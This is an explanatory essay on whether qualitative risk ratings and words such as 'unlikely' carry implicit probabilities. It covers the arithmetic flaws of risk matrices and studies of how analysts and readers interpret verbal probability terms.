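# The argument that qualitative risk ratings already contain implicit probabilities

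## What is the argument that risk ratings already contain probabilities?

Risk assessment means judging what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. A quantitative assessment expresses these judgements as figures, while a qualitative one uses ratings, which are levels from an ordered list, such as "very low" or "4 out of 5". *Why quantify risks?* (2016), an article from DNV, a company that assesses industrial safety, says that much if not most risk assessment outside finance is qualitative. Defenders of ratings often say that a number for a rare or unprecedented event is falsely precise. A common reply is that whoever gives the rating has already assumed a probability without stating it.

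Suppose a regional safety committee can fund only one project: strengthening the river's flood defences or preparing for a major accident at a chemical plant of a new design. Floods happen about one year in ten and cause $20 million of damage each time. The accident would cause $10 billion of damage, but no plant of this design has ever had one, so the committee refuses to estimate its probability. It rates the likelihood "low" and funds the flood defences.

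One way to find out what the committee has assumed is to compare expected losses, where an expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. For floods, this is 0.1 × 20 million, or 2 million dollars a year. The accident has the same expected loss if its yearly probability is 2 million divided by 10 billion, or 1 in 5,000. So putting floods first makes sense only if the accident is less likely than that, though nobody on the committee said so. "Below 1 in 5,000 a year" is an implicit probability, which is a probability (here a range) that someone's words, scores or choices commit them to although they never stated it.

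The calculation assumes that the two projects cost the same, that each removes the same share of its risk, and that the committee wants to reduce expected loss. The last assumption may not hold. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025), an introduction to the method by a Stanford engineer, calls expected value an insufficient measure of risk because a risk-averse person gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. A committee that especially dreaded the 10-billion-dollar accident would have to think its probability was even lower than 1 in 5,000 before it could put floods first.

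### Ratings, probabilities and false precision

A rating such as "low" or "2 out of 5" belongs to an ordinal scale, which fixes the order of its levels but not the distances or ratios between them. Finishing fourth in a race, for example, doesn't mean taking twice as long as the runner in second. Probabilities do have meaningful ratios, so an event with probability 0.2 is twice as likely as one with probability 0.1. It therefore makes sense to multiply 10 billion dollars by a probability, but not by a rating of "low".

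*Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (Stark, 2022), a statistician's attack on ungrounded models, sets out the main meanings of "probability". On the frequency theory, the probability of heads is the share of heads that a coin would approach over endless tosses. This suits dice and coins, but nobody can rerun the next 50 years to count the earthquakes. On the subjective theory, a probability measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on measurement and risk, described a way to measure such a belief in *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. Someone who claims to be 80% sure of a statement can choose between winning $1,000 if it is true and spinning a dial that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. Anyone who prefers the dial is less than 80% sure. The reply to the critics of numbers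 depends on the subjective sense, since the chemical plant has no record of accidents to count.

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports. For example, DNV reports that when different teams carried out quantitative assessments of the same chemical installation, their results varied widely, although each report would have looked exact on its own. In *War and Chance*, a study of uncertainty in foreign policy, Friedman (2019) traces to Aristotle the principle that an educated person seeks only as much exactness as the subject allows. On this view, a committee that rates a risk "low" without giving a number is being suitably modest.

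Stark objects more radically, doubting that every uncertainty has a probability. He coins the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number and then concluding that it must mean something because it is quantitative. He allows that the subjective theory of probability may serve people betting their own money (the committee is betting other people's), but says it makes probability a statement about the speaker's state of mind rather than the physical world. He also cites the statistician Lucien Le Cam's complaint that the theory blends all forms of uncertainty "in the same barrel".

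The committee can answer the objection that a single figure is too exact by giving a range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. But if the objection is that there is no quantity to estimate, a range doesn't help, because it would be as meaningless as a single figure.

### The reply, step by step

Set out as premises, the reply runs like this:

1. People use ratings to choose which risks to reduce.
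2. A sensible choice between risks depends on how likely they are, as well as on how bad they would be.
3. So people who choose by ratings and refuse numbers have still made a judgement of probability. They have concealed it, where they thought they had avoided it.
4. Other people can check a stated judgement, and they cannot check a hidden one.

The conclusion is that the committee should say its number aloud.

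Hubbard makes the argument most bluntly in *The Limits of Expert Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *The Failure of Risk Management*. He writes that businesses ask experts to assess probabilities "either directly or indirectly", and he counts "there is a 10% chance this project will fail", "it is unlikely" and "a 2 on a scale of 1 to 5" as three ways of doing so. Official guidance on qualitative methods takes a similar position. *Qualitative risk characterization in risk assessment*, a chapter of guidelines on microbes in food from the FAO (the UN's food agency) and the World Health Organization, states that a qualitative assessment is more than a literature review and "must also arrive at some conclusion about the probabilities of outcomes". That is a strong admission from people who were defending the usefulness of ratings, though such a conclusion could still be as loose as "less likely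 than that other risk".

Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that words like "likely" are just a worse scale than percentages for the same thing. Alexander imagines an expert who calls a Mars landing before 2050 "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, though to different degrees. "Likely" and "unlikely" offer two options, a few adverbs make it four, and whole percentages make it a hundred. He answers the objection that percentages are falsely precise by citing forecasting records. Events that practised forecasters call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and for the best forecasters even the second digit carries information.

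Alexander also separates a probability from the amount of knowledge behind it. The chance of heads is 50% for a coin known to be fair, and also for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. The number describes only how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it can ask. This is a good answer to the objection that anyone who gives a figure is claiming expertise. Alexander extends the argument to the chance that AI destroys humanity, though he grants that people hold such figures less firmly. His forecasting evidence is weaker for catastrophes, because it comes from questions that were settled soon enough for someone to score the forecasts. Whole percentages are also too coarse for the committee's problem, since 1 in 5,000 rounds to zero.

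### Where the premises are weak

It seems almost undeniable that sensible choices depend on likelihood. Friedman argues that nobody can support a foreign policy decision without believing its chances of success are large enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. Someone who thought such chances unknowable could never say that one option was better than another, and most policy debate would be pointless. DNV points out that a quantitative study is worth its cost only if the risk is big enough, so even deciding to skip one requires some view of the risk.

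Still, "large enough" is a threshold, and a person can believe a chance clears it without having a particular figure in mind. Many choices need only a relative judgement. Heard (2019), reviewing *War and Chance* under a pen name in a CIA journal, notes that Friedman faults advisers for judging a policy's chances only relative to the other options. Heard answers that governments rarely reopen a whole policy framework, so they often want the relative judgement. He also describes policymaking as a mixture of existing commitments, bureaucratic infighting and domestic politics, in which estimates of uncertainty are useful but not decisive. If the committee chose the flood defences because the mayor had promised them, we can infer little about the chemical plant from its choice.

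FAO lists a further exception for consequences so unacceptable that safeguards are needed "whatever the risk probabilities". This cannot be literally right, because FAO says in the same guidance that no more need be done about a risk indistinguishable from zero. A person who follows both rules must therefore still judge that the risk is more than negligible, which is a very weak probability judgement.

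According to FAO, "negligible" can mean that an assessor cannot distinguish the risk from zero, or that a manager thinks reducing it further is not worth the money. Only the first is a judgement of likelihood. Paté-Cornell argues more generally that qualitative methods often mix facts with preferences. Her point supports using numbers, as she intends, but it also weakens the simple argument that ratings already contain probabilities. If "low" can mean "we would rather spend the money elsewhere", the rating may contain no probability to extract, and the committee would have to form one for the first time.

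If someone has made many forecasts, it is straightforward in principle to check whether about 90% of the things they called 90% likely happened. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. A single event provides much less evidence. In April 2011 President Obama asked advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to Friedman, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and the teams assigned to argue the sceptical side said as little as 30 or 40%. Obama later said that such figures had "disguised uncertainty". The figures did expose a disagreement, since the unit head and the deputy director could both have said "probably" and never noticed that they differed. But the people in the room did not know how to resolve it, and bin Laden's presence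 in the compound could not show whether 95% or 60% had been the better estimate.

Hubbard answers doubts of this kind by asking what the number would replace. In a February 2010 comment on *The failure of risk management* (2010), a review of his book on the blog Eight to Late, he rejected the idea that quantitative models are flawed merely because they failed to predict events exactly. Intuition is also a model, he wrote, and it gave nobody an exact forecast of the financial crisis. He wanted to know "over the long run, which model performs better". This seems the right comparison. Critics of numbers often judge them against perfect foresight without testing the committee's intuition at all.

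Hubbard's test depends on a long-run track record, and for an accident that has never happened, neither the number nor the gut feeling has one, so the test can't compare them. The number may also do harm in the meantime. Hubbard warned in the Clearer Thinking interview that a structured, formal-looking method raises people's confidence even when it makes their decisions worse. He usually applies that warning to scoring schemes, but it applies just as well to a made-up probability.

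DNV takes a more moderate position, which is perhaps easier to defend. It rejects precision as a reason to quantify, and finds the advantages for very rare disasters "less than overwhelming" because the estimates are most uncertain there. It sees more value in two practical uses. Numbers can be added up, so an offshore platform's operator can combine the risks of fire, explosion, structural failure and helicopter crashes into one total. They also let the operator compare a safety measure's cost with its benefit. For DNV, the main advantage is discipline, because to produce a figure analysts must work through causes and consequences systematically and leave a trail that others can examine. The effort can be worthwhile even though the final numbers "may not be very robust or believable". This supports a weaker form of the premise about checking, in which outsiders can check the reasoning behind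 a stated probability even when they cannot check the probability against events.

### Four claims that people run together

"Ratings already contain probabilities" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

The argument can be a claim about arithmetic. An organisation that multiplies a likelihood score of 4 by a severity score of 5 treats the scores as quantities with meaningful ratios, whatever its staff believe. Anyone can test this by examining the formula. The familiar defects of risk matrices (grids that combine a likelihood rating and a severity rating into one priority level) are relevant to this version of the argument.

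The argument can also be a claim about language, that words such as "unlikely" stand for ranges of probability. Supporting this claim requires evidence of what writers mean and what readers understand, which may differ. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. Friedman reports that the officer who wrote the phrase later put the Chiefs' view at about three in ten, while the head of the Marine Corps had thought the plan should work.

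The argument can also be a claim about behaviour, namely that choices reveal probabilities, as the flood defences seemed to reveal "below 1 in 5,000". Supporting this claim requires evidence about everything else that shaped the choice, including costs, aims and the available options.

Finally, it can be a claim about rationality, that people ought to have probabilities for such events whether or not they do. Surveys and audits can't establish this, so it needs a philosophical argument. Its defenders usually turn to coherence theorems, which are meant to show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability expose themselves to certain loss.

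The claim about formulas does not apply to the committee's rating, because the committee did no arithmetic with it. The claims about language and behaviour do apply, but they may imply different probabilities. If residents take "low" to mean about 5%, that is 250 times the highest probability consistent with the spending decision. If the members insist that they have no degree of belief about the accident, only an argument about rationality could justify saying that they should have one.

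## What numbers does a risk matrix take for granted?

Suppose the safety committee now adopts a risk matrix. The usual form has five rows for likelihood and five columns for severity, and an assessor places each hazard in a cell by rating it from 1 to 5 on each scale.

Many organisations score each cell by multiplying its likelihood level by its impact level. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix B* includes such a grid, with scores from 1 (rare, very low impact) to 25 (almost certain, very high impact). NHS Fife, a Scottish health board, grades the same products as very low risk (1 to 3), low (4 to 6), moderate (8 to 12) or high (15 or more). Many matrices also colour the grades, from green for the lowest to red for the highest.

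### What multiplying and adding require

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults of such schemes. A central one is that they do arithmetic with ordinal levels. Replacing the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with any other rising numbers preserves the information in an ordinal scale, but it can change how the multiplied scores compare. For example, the cells (1, 4) and (2, 2), with likelihood written first, both score 4 when multiplied. If the levels are relabeled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, the same cells score 125 and 25, even though the hazards have not changed.

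Multiplication gives a meaningful result if the level numbers are proportional to real quantities, so that level 4 is twice as likely, or twice as bad, as level 2. Few people would accept that assumption if asked. *Risk matrices* (Pickering, 2010) includes a workplace scale whose lowest severity is "no injury" and whose highest is a fatality. Anyone who numbers those levels 1 to 5 and multiplies treats a death as five times as bad as no injury.

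Most scales make more sense if each step multiplies the quantity by some factor. Suppose the factor is ten on both scales. Then the likelihood at level i is a × 10^i and the loss at level j is b × 10^j, where a and b are constants, so the expected loss in cell (i, j) is proportional to 10^(i + j). This gives 10^5 for (1, 4) and 10^4 for (2, 2), but multiplying the levels gives both cells a score of 4. Multiplying the levels can also put cells in the wrong order. Cell (1, 5) scores 5 and cell (3, 2) scores 6, but the expected loss in (1, 5) is ten times as large.

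The right operation on scales like these is addition, because the exponents add. Krisper describes a car-safety standard, ISO 26262, in which engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and add the ranks. He objects that ordinal ranks don't support addition either. That is true of ranks alone, but if every step on every scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, the sum tracks expected loss. Adding therefore replaces the assumption that each step is a fixed amount with the assumption that it is a fixed ratio.

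Adding a cell's two levels can set different priorities from multiplying them. Cell (1, 5) scores higher than (2, 3) when the levels are added (6 to 5) but lower when they are multiplied (5 to 6). Talbot (2017), a specialist in security risk, adds the levels in *What's right with risk matrices?*, a defence of the method, and wrongly remarks that multiplying would set the same priorities.

A risk matrix may also give likelihood and severity different weights. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army grid whose scores equal 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the severity level, so one step of severity counts as much as one and a half steps of likelihood. If a likelihood step means a factor of ten, a severity step must mean a factor of about 32 for the scores to follow expected loss. Wall found no explanation of the weights. Combining different kinds of harm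 into one severity score also implies a rate of exchange between them, such as between money and lives. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the UK's National Risk Register, describes scoring each kind of harm from 0 to 5, including deaths and economic cost, and combining the results into one figure.

### A rare catastrophe against a common loss

The arithmetic matters most for tail risks, which are very unlikely events with very large losses. The likelihood bands below come from Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), a public risk grid for an English county. The national bands are similar. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a future pandemic at level 4, which it also equates with a likelihood of 5–25%. The loss bands are illustrative.

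| Level | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below $100,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | above 25% | above $100 million |

A 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $50 million, is rated 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, so it scores 10. A 20% chance of losing $5 million, an expected loss of $1 million, is rated 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity, so it scores 12. An organisation that deals with its highest scores first will therefore deal with the second risk before the first, although its expected loss is fifty times smaller.

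Risk aversion cannot justify that order, because it gives the $10 billion loss even more weight. The opposite attitude comes closer to justifying it. Wall cites research in which people feel large losses less than proportionally, roughly as the loss raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. Even at a power of 0.5, the larger loss counts for about 45 times as much as the smaller one and is 40 times less likely, so it still ranks slightly higher.

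The order also depends on which end of the scale is numbered 1. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a petroleum engineering article, summarises Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel's survey of 30 oil-industry papers. In five of those papers, the levels were numbered so that low scores meant high risk. With that numbering, the catastrophe scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the smaller loss scores 2 × 3 = 6. The catastrophe moves to the top of the list because the lower score now means the higher risk.

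Much of the trouble comes from range compression, in which one level covers very different risks. JPT describes a matrix whose top severity band starts at $20 million, so a loss of that size would get the same severity score as a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout.

Range compression would also mislead the committee. Its floods (10% a year, $20 million) have likelihood 4 and severity 4, so they score 16. The chemical accident has severity 5 and scores 5, 10 or 15 at the first three likelihood levels, so it ranks below the floods until its yearly probability reaches 5%. Yet its expected loss overtakes theirs at a probability of only 0.02%. Just short of 5%, its expected loss is almost $500 million a year, compared with $2 million for the floods.

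Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales, which separate hazards better when their risks span a wide range. If the likelihood levels are scored 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 and the loss levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, then of the two tail-risk cells, the catastrophe scores 50,000 and the smaller loss 12,500. The two are now in the right order, but the scores reduce a fiftyfold difference to a fourfold one, mostly because the top loss band has no upper limit.

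### Colours and lines of equal risk

Ratings that use only words make these errors too. In *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems*, Cox, Babayev and Huber (2005) studied "high", "medium" and "low" ratings for risks from antimicrobial drugs in animals. They showed that rating systems that meet seemingly reasonable conditions will make two kinds of error. They will rate some smaller risks higher than larger ones, and they will give some uninformative ratings, such as "high" for risks that may be arbitrarily small, or the same label for risks that differ by many orders of magnitude. If most risks are small and a few are large, such ratings can be useless to a decision-maker because they don't show which risks are large.

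Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, repeats an earlier example in which verbal ratings reverse a numerical ranking. Two germ weapons are scored from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence, where 1–2 is low, 3–4 is medium and 5–6 is high. Weapon A scores 3, 3 and 6, so it is rated medium, medium and high. Weapon B scores 4 on all three, so it is rated medium on each. A is the greater threat according to the verbal ratings, but if the three qualities multiply, B ranks higher, with 64 to A's 54.

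Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked how a matrix would need to be coloured to agree even roughly with likelihood times severity. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, goes through the proofs. If both scales run from 0 to 1, all points with the same risk lie on a curve where likelihood × severity is constant, so if severity doubles, likelihood must halve. The curve slopes downwards, but the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so a boundary between colours can only approximate it with a staircase.

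Wherever the designer draws the stepped boundary between grades, it implies some rate of exchange between likelihood and severity. Pickering shows that if "high" means a risk above two-thirds, only three cells of a 5 by 5 grid contain any high risk, but if it means above 0.4, eight do. NHS Fife's matrix grades "unlikely and major" as moderate and "remote and extreme" as low. If those grades follow expected loss, they imply, even without the scores, that going from remote to unlikely multiplies the likelihood by more than going from major to extreme multiplies the harm.

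Cox proposed three conditions for a sensible colouring. The first, weak consistency, requires every point in a red cell to have a higher risk than every point in a green cell, so red and green cells can't share an edge. Suppose a green cell covers severities from 0.4 to 0.6, the red cell beside it covers 0.6 to 0.8, and both cover likelihoods from 0.2 to 0.4. A hazard in the green cell with likelihood 0.39 and severity 0.59 has a risk of 0.23, while one in the red cell with likelihood 0.21 and severity 0.61 has a risk of 0.13. A red cell also can't lie in the bottom row or the left column, because every cell there contains points whose risk is almost zero. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

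Under the second condition, betweenness, a hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise steadily must pass through an intermediate colour on the way from green to red. No 2 by 2 grid can satisfy this. The third condition, consistent colouring, requires equal risks to have the same colour. No grid can achieve that everywhere, so Cox applies it only to red and green and allows errors in the middle colours.

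Together, the conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green and rule out red in the second column and the second row from the bottom. With three colours, only one pattern is possible for a 3 by 3 grid and only one for a 4 by 4. Few designers seem to follow these rules. According to JPT, most of the oil-industry papers had inconsistently coloured cells.

The green bottom row gives the lowest priority to every hazard in the lowest likelihood band, whatever the damage, which is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophes. Cox's reasoning assumes that both scales have a maximum, but a band such as "above $100 million" has none. Under the table's bands, a 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion falls in a green cell with an expected loss of $50 million, while a 30% chance of losing $110 million falls in the red corner with an expected loss of $33 million. Because the green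 hazard has the larger expected loss, the colouring that Cox derived violates his own first condition.

Even when all three conditions hold, the colours rarely guarantee which of two hazards is worse. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of random pairs of hazards. Pickering repeats his calculation for a 5 by 5 grid with three red cells and 17 green ones. Only a red hazard and a green hazard are certain to be in the right order, and the chance of drawing first a red and then a green is 3/25 × 17/25, or about 8%. Counting both orders of drawing doubles this to 16%. Pickering infers that, more than 90% of the time, the matrix cannot rank two risks correctly. This is too harsh, because a red hazard will usually be worse than a yellow one, even though the colours can't guarantee it.

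### When the worst hazards are also the rarest

Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a random choice would do better. This can happen when severity and likelihood are negatively correlated, so that worse hazards tend to be rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example, a 2 by 2 grid that rates a hazard "low" if its likelihood and severity are both low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise.

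Suppose each scale runs from 0 to 1 and is divided at 0.5, and likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 has likelihood 0.15, so its risk (severity times likelihood) is 0.09, and its rating is "medium". A hazard with severity 0.4 has likelihood 0.35, so its risk is 0.14, yet its rating is "low". No medium hazard has a risk above 0.125 and no low hazard has one below it, so a person who trusts the ratings gets every comparison between a medium and a low hazard wrong, while guessing at random would get half of them right.

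Frequency and severity are probably often negatively correlated, since organisations try hardest to prevent their worst accidents. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's in which a matrix rates frequent small events too low. A pipe that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week. Under a US military standard, it would arguably rate "medium", while a leak of 10 pounds once a week would rate "high". Both spills fall in the top frequency band, so the matrix separates them only by the size of each spill.

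Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on Canadian data about 12 infections in donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The "low" category showed range compression, covering calculated risks from 0.003 to 3. But the colours put the real infections in the right order. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

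This is somewhat reassuring for users of matrices, but the benchmark also depended partly on judgement. The researchers had assigned the severities as powers of ten, from 10 to 100,000. Their figures make Epstein–Barr virus, present in 90% of donors, 900 times as great a risk as HIV. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to doubt the severities, and therefore the calculated risks that the colours had to match.

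### A matrix used only to sort

Vatanpour and colleagues advise keeping matrices but not letting them determine the decision. Talbot goes further and argues that most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix in isolation. He says a matrix gives a rough order of priority and prompts a good discussion, which can be worth more than the rating. A risk in the top ten needs attention, he says, and whether it ranks third or fourth hardly matters. He imagines a team that rates a slip on a wet kitchen floor "unlikely", which prompts it to check the incident reports, where it finds more than seven cases in ten years. Talbot adds that even a low-rated leak may be worth fixing, because a plumber is cheap.

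A matrix without scores or colours also needs far fewer assumptions. If one hazard lies in a higher band than another on both scales, it has the larger expected loss wherever the band limits are set. This rule requires no ratios, and for hazards spread evenly over 25 cells it ranks 32% of pairs, twice the share that Cox's colours guarantee on the 5 by 5 grid.

It doesn't settle which hazard should take priority when one is likelier and the other is worse. The committee faces this problem in choosing between floods and a chemical accident, and it arises in almost any choice between a tail risk and an everyday one. If the committee gives the two cells different priorities based on expected loss, it has assumed after all how much likelihood offsets how much severity.

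A risk matrix can avoid most assumptions about numbers if its cells are used to decide something other than the order of spending. The British Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* warns against relying on a matrix alone for high-consequence issues, but allows using one to identify them for more detailed study. A rule that sends every severity-5 hazard to a specialist, however unlikely it seems, requires almost no assumptions about probability.

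When an organisation multiplies its ratings, the argument is right that the scores rank risks by expected loss only if the levels stand in fixed ratios. But the people who use the scores may not have those ratios in mind. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 1,273 British adults were given descriptions of flood risks, some as grids and some as text. All were told that each level meant five times the one before. Participants who saw the levels labelled 1 to 5 averaged 7.61 out of 18 on questions about comparing risks, while those who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39. Professional assessors may do better than these members of the public, but the first group often failed to reason with a ratio they had been told.

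We therefore can't infer an assessor's beliefs from her scores. A committee member who rates the chemical accident 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity gives it a score of 5, against 16 for the floods. She doesn't have to believe the accident is about a third as serious as the floods, and she might reject the idea if a colleague stated it. The formula's scores make sense only if that ratio holds, but whether she had any probability in mind when she chose "1" depends on what she meant by it.

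## What probabilities do people read into words such as "unlikely"?

A writer who uses a word such as "unlikely" may have one probability in mind, and her readers may think of another. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the Bay of Pigs plan to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force of Cuban exiles had a "fair chance" of success. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the Chiefs left their figure of about 30% out of the report, and President Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were favourable. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected readers to understand "not too good".

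Kennedy had some reason for his reading, because just before the famous phrase the Chiefs had assessed the plan's initial military prospects favourably. They also said that ultimate success would depend on political factors, namely a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. It is hard to tell whether their "fair chance" already allowed for the possibility that no uprising would come. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, an official digest of the documents, makes the fair chance conditional on significant local support developing within two days. Suppose the Chiefs meant 30% on that condition, thought such support had an even chance of developing, and expected certain failure without it. The overall chance would then be 15%. So Kennedy could have misunderstood the Chiefs even if they had written "30%", unless they had also said what the 30% was a chance of.

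### Attempts to fix the meanings

Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that in March 1951 he and his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds they had meant. Kent's answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

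This story only partly supports the claim about language. Each board member could give a number when Kent asked, as we would expect if the claim were true. But the members had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on a probability, so the board as a whole had no implicit number.

Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a table. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence they usually had. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. He conceded that there were probably just as many poets among the readers, and that these readers would miss a carefully chosen meaning.

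In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark tested how closely people already agreed on what such expressions mean. He asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to give percentages for common expressions, and counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most frequent one. "Unlikely" met this standard. Its most frequent answer was 20%, and about four-fifths of each group answered within ten points of that. "Possibly" and "serious possibility" did not meet it, since only about half the answers were that close.

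Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numerical equivalents for every expression. This is good evidence that intelligence professionals thought it legitimate to translate such words into numbers, though Wark suspected that some who disapproved had not replied. When a respondent marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded the mean, which hid some vagueness. A person who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as having answered 50%.

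The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now prescribes a scale for all of them. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Directive 203, has seven bands, from "almost no chance" or "remote" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Its definitions differ from Kent's and from the ranges on which Wark's respondents agreed:

| Expression | Kent | Wark | ODNI |
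|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | 80–100% | 95–99% |
| Probable or likely | 63–87% | 60–80% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | 20–45% |

The most common meaning of "unlikely" in Wark's survey was 20%, the bottom of ODNI's band. Analysts may not follow the scale either. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says they are "quite unlikely" to use it, which it defines as less than 30% of the time. ODNI doesn't define "quite unlikely", but the upper limits of its bands are 45% for "unlikely" and 20% for "very unlikely".

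These scales are least helpful for rare catastrophes. Kent's lowest band covers roughly 2% to 12%, and ODNI's starts at 1%. The safety committee's threshold for the chemical accident, 1 in 5,000 a year, is a fiftieth of ODNI's minimum. An analyst who thought the chance was one in a million would have to call it "remote", the same term used for a 3% chance, or go outside the scale.

### How readers interpret the words

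Ordinary readers seem to agree less than Wark's professionals did. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites research by Ruth Beyth-Marom from the early 1980s in which people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30%, which is less than an even chance, to 80%.

Official definitions help only if readers apply them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each term, participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the probability that the authors meant. Some participants saw no definitions, some could freely consult the IPCC's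 table, and others saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". The last format produced better agreement than either of the others.

A table at the front of a report is therefore a weak remedy, and stating the number worked best. Without the number, readers allow for much lower probabilities than the IPCC intends. When researchers asked 347 Americans about "very likely", two methods of turning the answers into a range gave 65–100% and 75–100%. If a scientist writes "very likely" because she thinks the chance is 95%, a reader may think it is 75%.

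What a word conveys also depends on context, including the base rate, or how often events of that kind usually happen. "A slight chance of snow" suggests a higher probability in January than in May. Even weather forecasters, who learn to associate certain phrases with particular percentages, vary as much as other people when the context changes. Wark did find that most expressions meant nearly the same in a sentence as on their own, but he tried only one sentence for each, all from intelligence reports.

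Suppose the committee calls the chemical accident "unlikely". A resident who knows that chemical plants seldom have such accidents will think of a probability much lower than Wark's consensus range of 10–30%. Her estimate then depends mostly on what she already knew about chemical plants, and very little on the committee's word.

Severity may instead raise her estimate. She may suppose that officials soften bad news, or that they wouldn't have mentioned a $10 billion accident if its chance were negligible. She could then read the same word as a higher probability for a disaster than for a minor spill, even if the committee meant the same probability in both cases.

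### Recovering numbers from published forecasts

If readers disagree about single words, they might still extract useful probabilities from a whole document. Lehner and colleagues developed a way to test this on forecasts that people had published in ordinary language:

1. The researchers extract every unconditional forecast from a document and keep its wording. From a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, for example, they took the forecast that Syria would provide a safe haven for exiled supporters of Saddam Hussein's party.
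2. Several readers write down the probability that they think the document conveys for each event, setting aside their own opinions. Three readers gave the Syrian forecast 90%, 95% and 70%, and the researchers used the average, 85%.
3. Other people judge whether each event happened. They see neither the document nor the readers' numbers, so they don't know whether the authors expected the event.
4. The researchers score the averages as they would score any other probability forecasts.

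They applied the method to 14 documents about international politics: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two declassified US intelligence estimates. The documents contained 237 forecast events. Three readers, all with professional experience of intelligence or policy, read all 14 documents, and all three inferred a probability for 201 of the events.

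The intraclass correlation between these readers was 0.702, so about 70% of the variation in their numbers came from differences between the events and the rest from differences between the readers. Agreement was fairly good, but some readers consistently inferred higher probabilities than others. The highest average for any reader was 71% and the lowest was 62%.

Some forecasts gave the three readers little basis for inferring a probability. The Iraq estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish militant group's safe haven in northern Iraq. From this, the readers inferred probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50% that Turkey would succeed. The people who judged the outcome disagreed about whether Turkey had succeeded, so the researchers could not score the forecast.

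They could score 187 events, of which 115 had happened. Calibration was good. The share of events that happened differed from the inferred probability by an average of 11 percentage points. For example, readers put 51 events at about 90%, and 41 of them (80%) happened. Readers had interpreted 11 of the documents years after publication, so they might have raised their numbers for events they knew had happened. But calibration was about as good for the three documents they read at the start of the forecast period.

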